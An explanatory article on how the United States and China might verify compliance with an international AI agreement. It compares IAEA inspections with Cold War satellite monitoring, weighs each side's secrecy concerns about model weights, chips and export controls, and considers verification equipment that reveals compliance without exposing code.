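People at the conference wanted a common standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but such a standard would not require international inspectors. Inspections would be harder for AI than for nuclear material, which inspectors can physically count, because a company can copy a model in minutes. The IAEA also has only limited access to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. As recognised nuclear powers, they accept its inspections only at civilian sites that they volunteer. The strictest inspections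 apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and neither government would want the equivalent role in AI.

Cold War agreements on strategic weapons offer a less intrusive model. From the first such agreement in 1972, each side accepted that the other would monitor it with satellites and similar means, and promised not to interfere. A similar promise about data centres would require little of either side and would make concealment a violation in itself, but the monitoring would not show what the chips were doing.

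### What each side would want to keep secret

Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have published a detailed objection to AI inspections, but their likely objections are easy to infer. Washington would worry about theft, and an American company would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near its weights or training methods. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless.

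The Chinese government would worry that declaring a company's computing power could help the United States enforce its export controls. An honest declaration could reveal which restricted chips the company had, where they were and who had supplied them. The US Commerce Department could then use it to block the remaining supply routes. Data centres may also do military or intelligence work that neither government would show to the other.

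Gan cites the arms control scholars Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan's calculations count only the resources that monitoring uses, not this security risk, so cooperation would be harder than his 19-month figure suggests.

Technology could limit what inspections expose. Baker and colleagues favour equipment, examined by both sides, that shows whether a company followed the rule without revealing its model, data or code. Scher describes AI systems that could search a company's code and report only signs of forbidden research. Such a system would need protection against manipulation, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had examined all the code. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had not hidden a back door in the equipment.

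These tools would do less to ease China's worry about chips, because a rule about training runs is hard to check without knowing how much computing power a company has. Washington could promise not to use declarations to enforce its export controls, but Beijing would have to trust that promise, since it could not easily tell whether a later sanction was based on a declaration or on ordinary intelligence.
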